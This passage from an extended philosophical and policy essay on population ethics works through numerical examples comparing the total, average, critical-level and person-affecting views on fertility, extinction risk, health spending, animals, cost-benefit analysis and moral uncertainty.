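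Céline Delacroix and twelve co-authors argue against policies to raise births in *Why pronatalism fails the planetary health test* (2026). According to the University of Ottawa's summary, they object that debates about falling fertility leave out climate change, biodiversity loss and resource depletion. They think societies can manage ageing through progressive taxes, stronger safety nets, easier labour migration and a larger role for older people. They also insist on women's freedom to make informed decisions about having children, at a time when funding for family planning is collapsing.

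Economists give this position some support. Bloom and his co-authors find that a good policy response can mitigate most of the harm that low fertility does to rich economies. Budolfson and colleagues' results are a strong argument against the claim that more births would cause much more warming, but they don't address biodiversity. Both camps also have relevant interests. The Musk Foundation helped fund Budolfson and colleagues' research, and Nater (2025), in *Population collapse?*, reports that Spears's institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, who campaigns for higher birth rates. Nater works for Population Connection, an advocacy group on the other side. These interests don't show that anyone's calculations are wrong.

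Even the argument from living standards depends on whose living standards count. In Budolfson and colleagues' model, higher fertility lowers income per head for the first few decades, because children cost money long before they work. The gains go mostly to people who are not yet born, and a policy that changes birth rates also changes who those people are. A person-affecting view that counts only people who will exist whatever we do would therefore count most of the costs and few of the gains. The average view counts both, and the total view also counts the value of the extra lives.

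Spears and Geruso also rely on that last consideration, since they believe that more good lives make the world better. Even if Delacroix and her co-authors are right that societies can manage ageing comfortably, a supporter of the total view would still see depopulation as a great loss. Conversely, if a larger population makes people better off, a government can support moderately higher fertility without accepting the total view. The value of extra lives makes the most difference if a larger population would leave each person slightly worse off.

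### Reproductive autonomy

In 1994 an international conference in Cairo affirmed that people have a basic right to choose how many children to have and when. The UN Population Division notes that the conference also affirmed a right to the information and means to do so. The right to choose rules out Romania's ban and China's penalties, whether or not they achieved their aims. A supporter of the total view can accept this right, because ranking outcomes does not commit them to letting the state do anything to bring about the best one.

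A government could support many policies that affect the birth rate, some raising it and others lowering it, without taking a view on how large the population should be. Revista IDEES describes a gap in low-fertility countries between the number of children people have and a lingering ideal of about two. Cheaper childcare or housing could help people there have the children they want. In other places, contraception would help women avoid births they do not want. Each of these policies would give people more control over their own lives, which is a reason to support it whatever the right population size is.

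Suppose the budget covers only one of two programmes. One would help 100,000 couples have a child they want, and the other would help 100,000 couples avoid having a child they do not want. If both matter equally to the couples, respect for autonomy gives no reason to prefer either. On the total view, the first programme is better if the children would have good lives and would not make other people much worse off. On a person-affecting view, the children's own happiness is no reason to choose the first programme.

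A government could treat autonomy as its only goal in this area and otherwise choose policies at random. Spears and Geruso reject the idea behind this, that people's choices settle what would make for a better future. Population size does result from those choices, but people make them under conditions that governments already influence, such as the price of housing and the effect of a child on a parent's career. A couple can also have every right to stop at one child even if the world would be better with more people in it.

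If everyone had exactly as many children as they wanted and the average was 1.6, nobody's autonomy would be at risk, but each generation would still be 24 per cent smaller than the last. Anyone who thinks extra lives are neutral would object only if the decline harmed other people. A supporter of the total view would also regret the missing lives but could agree that the government should not force anyone to have a child.

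## Decisions on which the views still disagree

Reproductive rights limit what a government may do about births, but they give little guidance on how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and meeting present needs, or between saving children and providing contraception. For such decisions, the deflationary argument works only if the rival views rank the same option first, even if they disagree about how much better it is.

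### A measure against extinction

Suppose that every life, present or future, has a well-being of 1, and that people now alive have half their lives left. A safety measure reduces the well-being of each of the 8 billion people now alive by 1 per cent of a life's total, a combined loss equal to the well-being of 80 million lives. It also lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live, about as many as would be born in 700 years at present rates.

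Extinction would deprive present people of 4 billion lives' worth of well-being, so reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points gives them an expected benefit of 4 million lives' worth. The total view adds 100 million for future people. A critical-level view subtracts the critical level *c* from the well-being of each future life.

| View | Gain (billions of lives' worth) | Worth the cost of 0.08 billion? |
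|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 0.004 | No |
| Total | 0.104 | Yes |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 0.1 | 0.094 | Yes |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 0.5 | 0.054 | No |

If only present people count, the measure is worth a sacrifice of up to 0.05 per cent of a life per person. On the total view, the limit is 1.3 per cent. The two views disagree only if the sacrifice is between these figures. On the critical-level view, the measure is not worth adopting if the critical level, *c*, is above 0.24, and if *c* were above 1, every future life would count as a loss.

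On the average view, the answer depends on how well past people lived. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived and extinction is otherwise unlikely. If past lives were half as good as future ones, survival would raise the average over all of history from 0.50 to 0.76. Making survival 0.1 percentage points more likely would then raise the expected average by 0.00026, but the measure's cost would lower it by 0.00038, so the measure would not be worthwhile. If past lives were only a tenth as good as future ones, the gain would be 0.00044 and the measure would be worthwhile. The threshold is about 22 per cent, below which the average view favours the measure. If the average also included wild animals with an average well-being near zero, the average view would again agree with the total view.

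Some philosophers consider futures with far more than 100 billion people. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) describes one with 10²⁰ flourishing people. On the total view, raising the chance of that future by one in a billion is worth 100 billion lives, more than ten times the well-being of everyone now alive. The critical-level view with *c* at 0.5 would also favor sacrificing the whole present generation for that increase. So would the average view if future lives were clearly better than past ones, because the losses of 8 billion people hardly lower an average over 10²⁰. With so many lives at stake, these three views agree, and the main disagreement is with person-affecting views. This disagreement matters even to someone who thinks the total view is probably wrong, if she chooses by expected moral value.

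### Person-affecting views and the quality of the future

Some philosophers think the procreation asymmetry, which counts miserable new lives as bad and happy ones as neutral, favours extinction. Nils Holtug argued that a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable and that, under the asymmetry, the happiness of the others would not make up for their misery.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this argument assumes a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Suppose one person exists at level 5. By the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok and Csaba, both at level 1, does not make the world worse. Adding Beom-seok at minus 1 and Csaba at 5 instead seems better, since Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. So adding them at these levels does not make the world worse than adding nobody, even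 though Beom-seok's life is bad.

This is the greediness that Broome described, and it can also cancel out good things. Mogensen points out that, for someone who accepts the asymmetry, the neutral value of the added lives might cancel out other benefits of humanity's survival, such as the preservation of art and science, so that survival would not be better than extinction.

Thomas compares three options. The first is to do nothing, which will probably lead to a great future but carries small, equal risks of extinction and of a drab future. The drab future has as many people as the great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living. The second option removes the risk of extinction but leaves present people worse off. The third leaves them equally worse off and replaces the drab future with a great one. He assumes that the drab future includes some bad lives, and that their expected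 badness exceeds the loss to present people.

Thomas works out four versions of the asymmetry, and none of them requires a government to pay to remove the risk of extinction. If the only alternative is to do nothing, two versions permit the payment and two forbid it. If the government can also pay to prevent the drab future, every version rules out doing nothing, because preventing that future is better. Supporters of the total view and of the asymmetry could therefore both spend heavily on the long-term future. They would agree about preventing misery but could still disagree about preventing extinction.

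### Cheap safeguards and ordinary development

The views also agree if a safeguard is cheap enough that people alive today would want it for their own benefit. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that many safeguards against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters meet this standard. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that a set of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion would lower the risk of one over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

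With a world population below 9 billion, the measures would reduce each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if only the benefits to those people are counted.

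The estimate of 0.1 points is a judgement, since no such catastrophe has happened. On these cautious assumptions, the measures would still be worthwhile for living Americans if they lowered the risk by only 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely.

The views disagree about more expensive measures, such as paying researchers not to develop dangerous technologies or building remote colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund these, governments might have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept this, and that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much. If they are right, a government could adopt the cheaper policy whatever its view of population ethics. But on the total view, even a small further reduction in risk could be worth a lot, so voters'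 unwillingness to pay for it would be regrettable.

Arrhenius and colleagues suggest instead that economic growth, technical progress and human development also make extinction less likely, for example by preventing wars and pandemics or leading to inventions that help people survive. Extra spending on a specific safeguard, such as deflecting asteroids, might then add little protection. Development would be worth pursuing on the average view because it makes people better off, and on the total view also because it protects humanity's future.

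Whether this works depends on how much development lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose the same budget could pay for development that gives 8 billion people an extra 1 per cent of a life's well-being each, or for a safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and does nothing else. With 100 billion future lives at stake, development is better on the total view if it lowers the risk by at least 0.023 points, about a quarter as much as the safeguard does. This threshold rises with the number of future lives, and with a trillion at stake it is 0.092 points, nearly the safeguard's full effect.

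The case for development is stronger if its benefits last. On the total view, making all future lives 0.1 per cent better is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, however many people will live. But later generations might have become just as rich anyway, in which case a development programme only brings their gains forward. Development can also create new dangers. Technical progress produced nuclear weapons, and Shulman and Thornley expect the number of people who could cause a biological catastrophe to grow. If faster growth raises the risk of extinction, the total view may support slower growth while a view that counts only present people supports faster growth.

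### Saving children, contraception and fertility treatment

Health services and charities face a smaller version of the same disagreement. Suppose one programme saves a newborn who will have 60 healthy years, a second provides contraception that prevents the birth of a child who would have had 60, and a third provides fertility treatment that leads to the birth of a child who will have 60. Suppose also that avoiding an unwanted birth is worth 2 healthy years to the mother, and having a child through treatment is worth 4 to the parents.

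| Result | Healthy years gained, counting only people who exist anyway | Healthy years gained, total view |
|---|---|---|
| A newborn survives | 60 | 60 |
| Contraception prevents a birth | 2 | −58 |
| Fertility treatment leads to a birth | 4 | 64 |

On both views, saving the newborn and helping the infertile couple are good if they cost nothing. The views disagree about whether contraception is good. If preventing 100 births costs as much as saving one newborn, a charity that counts only people who exist anyway should choose contraception, which gains 200 years, compared with 60 for saving the newborn. On the total view, the charity should save the newborn. The conflict is smaller if women who avoid a birth have a child later instead. If 29 of every 30 prevented births are only delayed, contraception is neutral on the total view.

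Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less. They mostly leave out lives that treatment creates. Keller and Chambers defend this in *Valuing infertility treatment*, arguing that QALYs measure improvements for patients and that conceiving a child does not improve that child's health. They cite a rule proposed by the health economist Jeroen Luyten that counts a future person's QALYs only if that person would exist whatever treatment the parents choose. Under this rule, screening for disease in a pregnancy that will continue counts as a benefit to the child, but IVF and contraception count as neither a benefit nor a loss to the child.

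Luyten's rule treats IVF and contraception consistently, but it is in effect a person-affecting view, so it runs into Parfit's non-identity problem. If doctors advise couples to delay conception while an infection is causing birth defects, then on a strict reading of the rule the advice has no health benefit for children, because couples who wait have different children from the ones they would otherwise have had.

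Keller and Chambers prefer to value fertility treatment by what people are willing to pay for it. They cite a survey in which the average Australian taxpayer would pay $2.23 a year to raise the success rate of each treatment cycle by one percentage point, which they convert to $223 per taxpayer for a "statistical baby". Comparing this figure with the cost of a birth also requires knowing how many taxpayers would pay and how many cycles would improve. If there were 10 million taxpayers and 80,000 cycles a year, for example, taxpayers would pay $22.3 million for 800 extra births, or about $28,000 each. This method includes benefits to parents that QALYs miss, but it counts the child's own life only as much as existing people care about it.

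England's official figures for IVF appear to leave out the benefit to the child. NICE's *Fertility prediction models and IVF access* (2026), an evidence review by the body that advises the health service, estimates that when infertility has no known cause, up to six cycles cost less than £20,000 per QALY for women aged 37 or younger. At 40, only the first two cycles cost less than £30,000 per QALY. Suppose the treatment needed for one birth costs £40,000 and gives the parents 2 QALYs, or £20,000 per QALY. Adding 60 QALYs for the child would reduce this to about £650 per QALY before any discounting, a figure few treatments match. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026), the health service funds treatment for only 24 per cent of the roughly 45,700 people who have IVF in England, so counting the child could greatly change how it spends its money.

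*How not to count the health benefits of family planning* criticises two research groups for counting the stillbirths and child deaths that contraception averts as benefits, without counting the lives of the babies who would have survived as a cost. Suppose contraception prevents 1,000 pregnancies, 50 of which would have ended in a stillbirth or a child's death. The groups' method would count the 50 averted deaths as a benefit and subtract nothing for the 950 children who would have lived. By the same reasoning, fertility treatment that led to 1,000 pregnancies would count as harmful because it caused 50 deaths. Analysts can avoid this result by counting both the deaths and the lives, or by counting neither, as Luyten's rule does.

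Charity evaluators have to make the same choice. GiveWell (2025), which directs donations to programmes in poor countries, compares benefits by giving them moral weights, and admits that it is not satisfied with its current weights. In its report on contraception, GiveWell counts better health, higher incomes and greater well-being as benefits. It gives no value to the lives that contraception prevents, but acknowledges that valuing them at even 20 per cent of existing lives would make family planning harmful on balance. A donor who gives these lives a modest weight, and assumes that contraception really does prevent them, could therefore conclude that family planning is harmful on balance without accepting the total view.

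### Animal numbers

Arrhenius and colleagues name animals as an exception to their deflationary argument. Natural selection and other ecological forces largely govern how many wild animals there are and how well they live. Suppose a lake feeds 1,000 fish and a new policy increases their food by a fifth. At first each fish eats better, but then more of the young survive, and the population grows until there are 1,200 fish living about as well as before. Policy may therefore change a species' numbers much more than its average welfare. Among humans, technology and culture weaken the link between resources and population size, and people who become richer often have fewer children.

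Human activity has already changed animal numbers on a large scale. Mogensen cites estimates that over forty years land vertebrate numbers fell by an average of 28 per cent and marine vertebrate numbers by 22 per cent. If these animals have slightly good lives, the decline is a loss on the total view. On a critical-level view it may be a gain, because any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is probably above the well-being of most wild animals. On the asymmetry, the missing good lives are neutral. If nearly all wild animals have bad lives, however, the decline is an improvement on all three views. Mogensen finds the arguments for that premise inconclusive.

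We may also face a real choice between A and Z when animals are counted. Suppose a region could support either a million people at level 100 or 10 billion small animals at level 0.02. Supporting the animals is better on the total view, because their total well-being is 200 million and the people's is 100 million. Limited resources are less likely to rule out a population like Z if it consists of small animals rather than humans, since a small animal might need very little to reach a neutral life. The comparison is speculative because nobody knows how to measure a mouse's well-being on a human scale, but it has the structure of the Repugnant Conclusion and concerns an ordinary decision about land.

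A critical-level view with the level at 5 ranks the people higher, but it gives the animals a value of minus 49.8 billion, so on this view almost any wild animal makes the world worse. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a lower critical level for species whose members' lives are less unified over time, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that their proposal brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than any number of flourishing people.

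Policy can change both the number and the welfare of farm animals. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some authors call these chickens' lives wretched, but the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk think they are worth living, since the birds have plenty of food and water and only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. Suppose a rule makes each chicken's life 10 per cent better but raises prices, so that farmers keep 20 per cent fewer. If the chickens' lives were already good, their average well-being rises by 10 per cent but their total falls by 12 per cent, so the average and total views disagree about the rule's effect on chickens. If their lives were bad and the rule makes them less bad, both the smaller number and the better treatment count in its favour on the total view.

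Counting animals can even reverse what the total view implies about human extinction. If each future person displaced 10,000 small animals like those in the land-use example, humanity's survival would prevent twice as much well-being as it produced. A lexical view could avoid this result by ranking one good human life above any number of such animal lives. The total view also avoids it if most wild animals have bad lives, or if future people preserve life on Earth after the Sun becomes too bright for it, in about a billion years. A government that accepted the total view and knew exactly how much a safeguard would reduce extinction risk could therefore still be unsure whether to pay for it, because it would not know whether the animals that people displace have lives worth living.

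## Testing a policy against a range of population values

When views in population ethics disagree about a policy, an analyst can work out how far a government would have to move from one view towards another before the best option changed. Budolfson and Spears propose making this a routine part of policy analysis, modelled on how analysts handle other disputed values, such as the discount rate.

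A project that costs £1 million now and returns £2.5 million in thirty years is worthwhile at any discount rate below 3.1 per cent. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which guides officials in judging public spending, sets a rate of 3.5 per cent for most effects over that period and 1.5 per cent for effects on life and health. So the project is worthwhile if the £2.5 million is the value of better health, but not if it is extra income. Someone who rejects both official rates can still compare their own rate with 3.1 per cent. Analysts likewise repeat safety calculations with different values of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

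### A formula with two adjustable values

Budolfson and Spears give each outcome the value

(*u* − *c*) × *n*^α.

Here *n* is the number of people and *u* is the equally distributed equivalent, which is average well-being, adjusted for inequality if the view is sensitive to it. The critical level *c* is zero or higher, and α runs from 0 to 1. When α is 0, *n*^α equals 1 for every population, so only *u* affects the ranking and the formula gives the average view. When α is 1, the formula gives the total view if *c* is zero and a critical-level view if *c* is positive. Values of α in between give variable-value views.

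Suppose policy P leads to 8 billion people at level 50 and policy Q leads to 10 billion people at level 45. P is better on the average view. Q is better on the total view, by 450 billion to 400 billion. The two policies tie when (50 − *c*) × 8^α = (45 − *c*) × 10^α, which gives

α = ln[(50 − *c*)/(45 − *c*)] / ln(10/8).

P is better below this value of α and Q is better above it.

| Critical level *c* | α at which P and Q tie | Level Q's people need to match P when α = 0.5 | Level they need when α = 1 |
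|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 44.7 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 45.8 | 42 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 47.4 | 45 |

If *c* is above 25, P is better at every α.

The last two columns show how strongly each view favours one policy. With *c* at zero and α at 0.5, Q's people need a welfare level of 44.7 for Q to match P. They are at 45, so Q is barely better. On the total view they need only 40, so Q is better by a wide margin. These required levels are easier to compare across views than the formula's values, because changing α changes the scale of those values. For example, P has a value of 50 when α is 0 and 400 billion when α is 1.

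The example so far leaves out people who lived in the past. If 100 billion people have already lived at level 20, the average over all of history is 22.2 with P and 22.3 with Q, so Q is better even on the average view. With *c* at 0 or 10, Q is now better at every α. With *c* at 25, Q is now better at every α below 1, where P was better before. Only the results for α = 1 stay the same. An analyst therefore has to report whose lives she counted as well as the values of α and *c*.

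### Reporting and using the switching points

The UK government already requires officials to calculate "switching values" for their preferred option. A switching value is the value of a key assumption at which the option stops being good value for money. Officials who give extra weight to gains for poorer households must also show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. With the official weights, £1,000 for a group on half the median income counts as about £2,460.

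A report on P and Q could include population values in the same way. It would state that, if only future people count, P is better on the average view and Q is better on the total view, and that with no critical level the ranking changes at α = 0.47. A minister who thinks that α should be at least 0.7 and *c* at most 10 could choose Q without settling on exact values. A minister who cannot decide whether α should be 0.3 or 0.8 would learn that her uncertainty affects the decision.

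Factual errors can move the switching point as much as ethical disagreement does. If Q leads to 9.5 billion people instead of 10 billion, the switching point with *c* at zero rises from 0.47 to 0.61, slightly more than when *c* goes from 0 to 10. Inequality also affects the switching point. If half of Q's people are at level 30 and half at level 60, their average is still 45, but *u* is 43.7 on the square-root formula used earlier, and the switching point is 0.60. A government might therefore learn more from a better forecast than from further argument about α.

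The test can also show the value of a compromise. Suppose a third policy, R, leads to 9 billion people at level 49. With *c* at zero, R is the best of the three when α is between 0.17 and 0.81. It is also close to the best at the extremes. On the average view, R scores 49 and P scores 50. On the total view, R scores 441 billion and Q scores 450 billion. R is never more than 2 per cent below the best policy, whereas P can fall 11 per cent below it and Q 10 per cent, so a government that cannot settle α has a good reason to choose R.

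### What official guidance assumes about population

Cost-benefit analysis usually takes the size of the population as given. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) tells analysts to forecast population growth as part of the baseline, which describes what would happen without a regulation. They use the same population for the case with the regulation unless they expect the regulation to change it. In its sections on baselines and on whose gains and losses count, the EPA does not explain how to value such a change. It says the most inclusive approach counts everyone a policy may affect, "regardless of where (or when) they live". This covers future people, but it does not settle whether a policy affects someone by causing her to exist.

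The EPA's test of efficiency makes this gap harder to fill. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off (EPA 2024, introduction). Analysts measure each gain by what the person would pay for it. But a person who will exist only if the policy goes ahead has no earlier position to compare with, and nobody can find out what she would pay to be born. An analyst who applies the test literally will leave out her well-being, as someone with a person-affecting view would, but still count the costs she imposes on others.

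The same introduction calls economic analysis a positive exercise, one that describes effects without making value judgements. In the chapter on discounting, however, the EPA (2024) accepts that the choice of how to weigh present and future generations "cannot be made on economic grounds alone". The choice between P and Q surely cannot be made on those grounds alone either.

US practice is also unsettled in more basic ways. The EPA's guidelines cite a revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance for all agencies. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2025) writes that the Trump administration revoked this revision after little more than two months, whereas the 2003 version had lasted 21 years. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that the EPA has adopted weaker standards for waste incinerators than it proposed in 2024 and has proposed relaxing controls on sterilisation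 plants, in both cases without estimating the lost health benefits. Testing a policy under different values of α and *c* does not correct an analysis that omits harm to people who are already alive.

The UK government limits appraisal to effects on UK residents and excludes "potential residents". The phrase may refer only to would-be migrants, but read literally it could also exclude a child who will be born only if a policy goes ahead. Officials count the benefits of roads and buildings over 60 years, so they include some people who are not yet born. The official value of preventing a death can't be used to value new lives, because it is based on small changes in risk to people who exist whether or not the policy goes ahead.

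The discount rate contains a less obvious assumption about population. The standard rule adds a preference for having well-being sooner to an allowance for growth in consumption per head, since an extra pound matters less to richer people. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) examine the measure of welfare behind this rule. The measure adds up the well-being from consumption in each period, with no term for the number of people, and one of the derivations of the rule they describe assumes a constant population.

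The missing term matters if the population grows. Suppose a project will produce £1 million when twice as many people are alive as today. If the money is shared equally, each person will get half as much as they would today. A government that averages well-being within each period should therefore give the £1 million half as much weight. On the total view it keeps its full weight, because twice as many people receive it. The standard rule makes no deduction for population growth, so in practice it follows the total view. To follow the period-by-period average, an analyst would have to add the population growth rate to the discount rate. With growth of 0.5 per cent a year, a benefit 60 years away would lose about a quarter of its weight.

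The measure of welfare is more explicit in models that estimate the social cost of greenhouse gases. Scovronick and colleagues report that essentially all cost-benefit climate models use the total view and fix the population in advance. They also ran a test much like the one Budolfson and Spears propose. In DICE, the United Nations' high population path is better than the low one at any critical level below an income of $43,915 a year, roughly the UK's income per head at the time. Even with the critical level at $10,000, which makes extra lives count as a loss for several decades, the high path is better over the model's 300 years because later people are much richer. So the ranking holds for a wide range of critical levels if incomes keep growing as they do in DICE.

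Climate policy cannot change population size in DICE, so the best carbon price is the same at every critical level. An official could easily mistake this result for agreement between ethical views. Varying α and *c* is informative only if the model allows policy to change the population.

The UK government bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its own emissions targets, not on estimates of climate damage. Any judgement about the value of future population therefore comes in earlier, when politicians choose the targets.

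### Views that the formula cannot represent

Person-affecting views depend on which people live under each policy, and *u* and *n* do not contain this information. Suppose that *u* is average well-being and that the same 8 billion people would live under both P and Q. If everyone under Q is at level 45, each of the 8 billion is worse off than under P, so a person-affecting view favours P. Now suppose that under Q the 8 billion are at level 51 and the 2 billion extra people are at level 21. The average is still 45, so the formula gives Q the same value as before, but Q is now better for each of the 8 billion. An analyst who wants to cover person-affecting views has to report the effects on people who would live under both policies separately.

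The formula also leaves out variable-value views, such as Ng's, that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by capping the value of numbers. Whenever α is above 0, *n*^α grows without limit, so with *c* at zero a large enough population of barely good lives beats any population of excellent ones. The omission matters less with only two options. If a capped view gives 10 billion people between 1 and 1.25 times the weight of 8 billion, some α between 0 and 1 ranks P and Q exactly as that view does. With several options of very different sizes, there may be no single α that reproduces the view's ranking.

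Asheim and Zuber's rank-based view is missing for a similar reason, since it also limits the value that extra people can add. Freeman and Groom include rank-based and prioritarian views among the frameworks that could in principle support cost-benefit analysis, so officials cannot dismiss these views as irrelevant.

### Choosing the range and acting on the result

An analyst who tests only values of α from 0.5 to 1, with *c* at zero, will find that Q is always better than P, while one who tests only values from 0 to 0.4 will find that P is always better. Budolfson and Spears expect all plausible values of α and *c* to favour policies such as complete decarbonisation by 2150. But deciding which values are plausible is itself an ethical judgement, and a target so far away leaves open most disputes about how fast to cut emissions.

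Budolfson and Spears reply in effect that analysts already make such judgements. They point out that climate modellers vary the discount rate and the aversion to inequality, and that tax analysts vary their estimate of how taxable income responds to tax rates. The tax example is weaker, because better data could settle how taxpayers respond. Discounting is a closer comparison, but analysts still have some evidence to constrain the range. The EPA notes that analysts can estimate two of the three numbers in the standard discounting formula from data, and have to assume or calibrate only the preference for having well-being sooner. Market behaviour offers no comparable estimate of α or *c*.

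A government could publish a single range for all departments, much as the UK sets one schedule of discount rates. Choosing the range would still be an ethical decision, but officials could not adjust it to favour a particular project.

Choosing the policy that is better over most of the range would also be a mistake. With *c* at zero, Q is better for 53 per cent of the values of α. Writing the formula with *n*^√β instead, where β runs from 0 to 1, would cover exactly the same views, but Q would be better for 78 per cent of the values of β. Because these percentages depend on how the formula is written, they are not evidence of which view is right.

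Budolfson and Spears conclude that uncertainty about population ethics is no important barrier to making policy, since analysts can at least measure how much the views disagree. This is convincing if one option is best throughout a reasonable range, or if there is a good compromise such as R. But if P and Q are the only options, a government that knows the ranking changes at 0.47 still has to choose between a value above 0.47 and one below it. Economists still dispute the discount rate, but governments can act because they adopt an official one. To do the same for population, a government would have to adopt official values of α and *c*, or weight the rival views by how likely each is to be right.

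## Choosing under uncertainty about which view is right

Suppose a minister has to choose between policies P and Q from the last section. P has 8 billion people at level 50, and Q has 10 billion at level 45. She counts only future people. She is 60 per cent confident in the average view, which favours P, and 40 per cent confident in the total view, which favours Q. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences. Advice to follow whichever view is true would not help her, because she does not know which one that is.

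### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to follow the view one finds most likely, so the minister chooses P without having to compare how much is at stake on each view. But Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, find the rule deeply unsatisfactory. If she had only 10 per cent credence in the view she found most likely, she might have to pick a policy that she was 90 per cent sure was much worse. She would also have no reason to find out what the other views imply, even if they were almost as likely.

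The rule's result also depends on how she counts views. Suppose she splits her 60 per cent confidence in the average view equally between two versions of it, both of which favour P. Each version now has 30 per cent, so the total view, at 40 per cent, is the single view she finds most likely. Under the rule she has to choose Q, although she is as confident as before that P is better.

### Expected moral value and the problem of comparison

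The main alternative is to maximise expected moral value, which means choosing the option with the highest average value across the rival views, weighted by one's credence in each. Supporters argue that people already deal with factual uncertainty this way. A cyclist locks her bike even though a theft on any given day is unlikely, because losing the bike would be much worse than the trouble of locking it. By the same reasoning, we should sometimes act on a moral view we think unlikely, if much more is at stake on that view than on the others.

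To average values across views, we need a common scale. Greaves and Ord compare population A, with 4 people at level 50, and population B, with 16 people at level 25. On the total view, B is better by 400 to 200. On the average view, A is better by 50 to 25. With equal credence in the two views, B is ahead by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But we could equally well multiply all the average view's values by a million. Its ranking of populations and the ratios between its differences in value would stay the same, yet A would now be ahead by about 12.5 million.

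Some philosophers conclude that values on different moral theories cannot be compared, which would make the rule useless. Others have proposed ways to put the theories on a common scale, such as finding a judgement on which they agree. For example, the total view and a view that counts only present people can agree on the value of improving a present person's health, and disagree only about whether future people count too.

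The minister could try this with the average view. If 8 billion people exist, giving one of them an extra unit of well-being raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. She multiplies the average view's values by 8 billion so that this benefit has the same value on both views. P is then worth 400 billion on both views, while Q is worth 360 billion on the average view and 450 billion on the total view. With her credences, P wins narrowly, by 400 billion to 396 billion. If she had treated one point of average well-being as equal to one point of total well-being, Q would have won by a huge margin, and would still have won if her credence in the total view were only one in a billion.

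A second proposal is to ignore what the theories are about and rescale their values so that each has the same spread, for example the same distance between the best and worst options.

A third proposal, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is that theories already share a universal scale. On their account, a total view on which everything matters twice as much is a different theory from the ordinary total view, even though both rank all options the same way. To compare the total and average views, one has to decide which version of each to believe, using intuitions about cases and theoretical considerations such as simplicity. They add that someone who comes to doubt her old theory should change her beliefs as little as possible, which rules out versions with arbitrary multipliers.

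In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), Makins proposed asking how much the chooser desires an option, supposing a given theory is true. One person's desires are easier to put on a single scale than the values of two theories. But for a public decision, someone would have to decide whose desires to use.

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that the difficulty is more basic, because the expected value is undefined under minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. Even if the expected value is defined, there are several reasonable ways to compare theories, so MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns against drawing quick practical conclusions from it. In the minister's choice, for example, two natural comparisons give opposite answers.

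### Why large numbers favour the total view

Greaves and Ord's main result, which they show for three scenarios, is that in some kinds of decision the choice of scale stops mattering once the numbers of people are large enough. The option with the highest expected moral value is then the one the total view favours, however low one's credence in that view, as long as it is not zero.

In the first case, we can add one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose the average is 50 and she is at 10. On the total view, adding her is a gain of 10, however many people already exist. On the average view, adding her to a population of *N* people lowers the average by 40/(*N* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Suppose we have 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view, and treat one point of each as equal. The expected gain is 0.1 and the expected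 loss is 39.6/(*N* + 1), so it is better to add her if there are already more than 395 people.

On variable-value views that cap the weight given to numbers, adding one more person to a large population also makes almost no difference. On person-affecting views that count only present people, or only people who will exist whatever we do, adding her is neutral. Variable-value views were meant to resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large. Greaves and Ord note that someone who divides her credence between the total and average views does the opposite.

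The result requires the scale to stay fixed as the population grows, as Greaves and Ord acknowledge. If we instead calibrate the average view by benefits to existing people, as the minister did, we have to multiply its values by *N*. The loss from adding the person is then 40*N*/(*N* + 1), which approaches 40 instead of zero. With 99 per cent credence in the average view, adding the person is a mistake at every population size. A supporter of the average view could reasonably prefer this calibration, since it keeps the average and total views in agreement about helping existing people. A large population therefore does not by itself determine whether to add one person.

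In the second scenario, which concerns human extinction, a policy makes present people slightly better off but creates a small chance that nobody will live after them. On the total view, the expected loss grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while the gain on views that favour the policy for benefiting present people stays the same size. With enough possible future people, the loss is therefore larger than the gain, even after we weight it by a low credence in the total view.

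In the third scenario, present people can make a sacrifice to settle other planets. The sacrifice is again limited, but on the total view the benefit grows with the number of settlements. The same reasoning applies if the sacrifice only makes settlement more likely.

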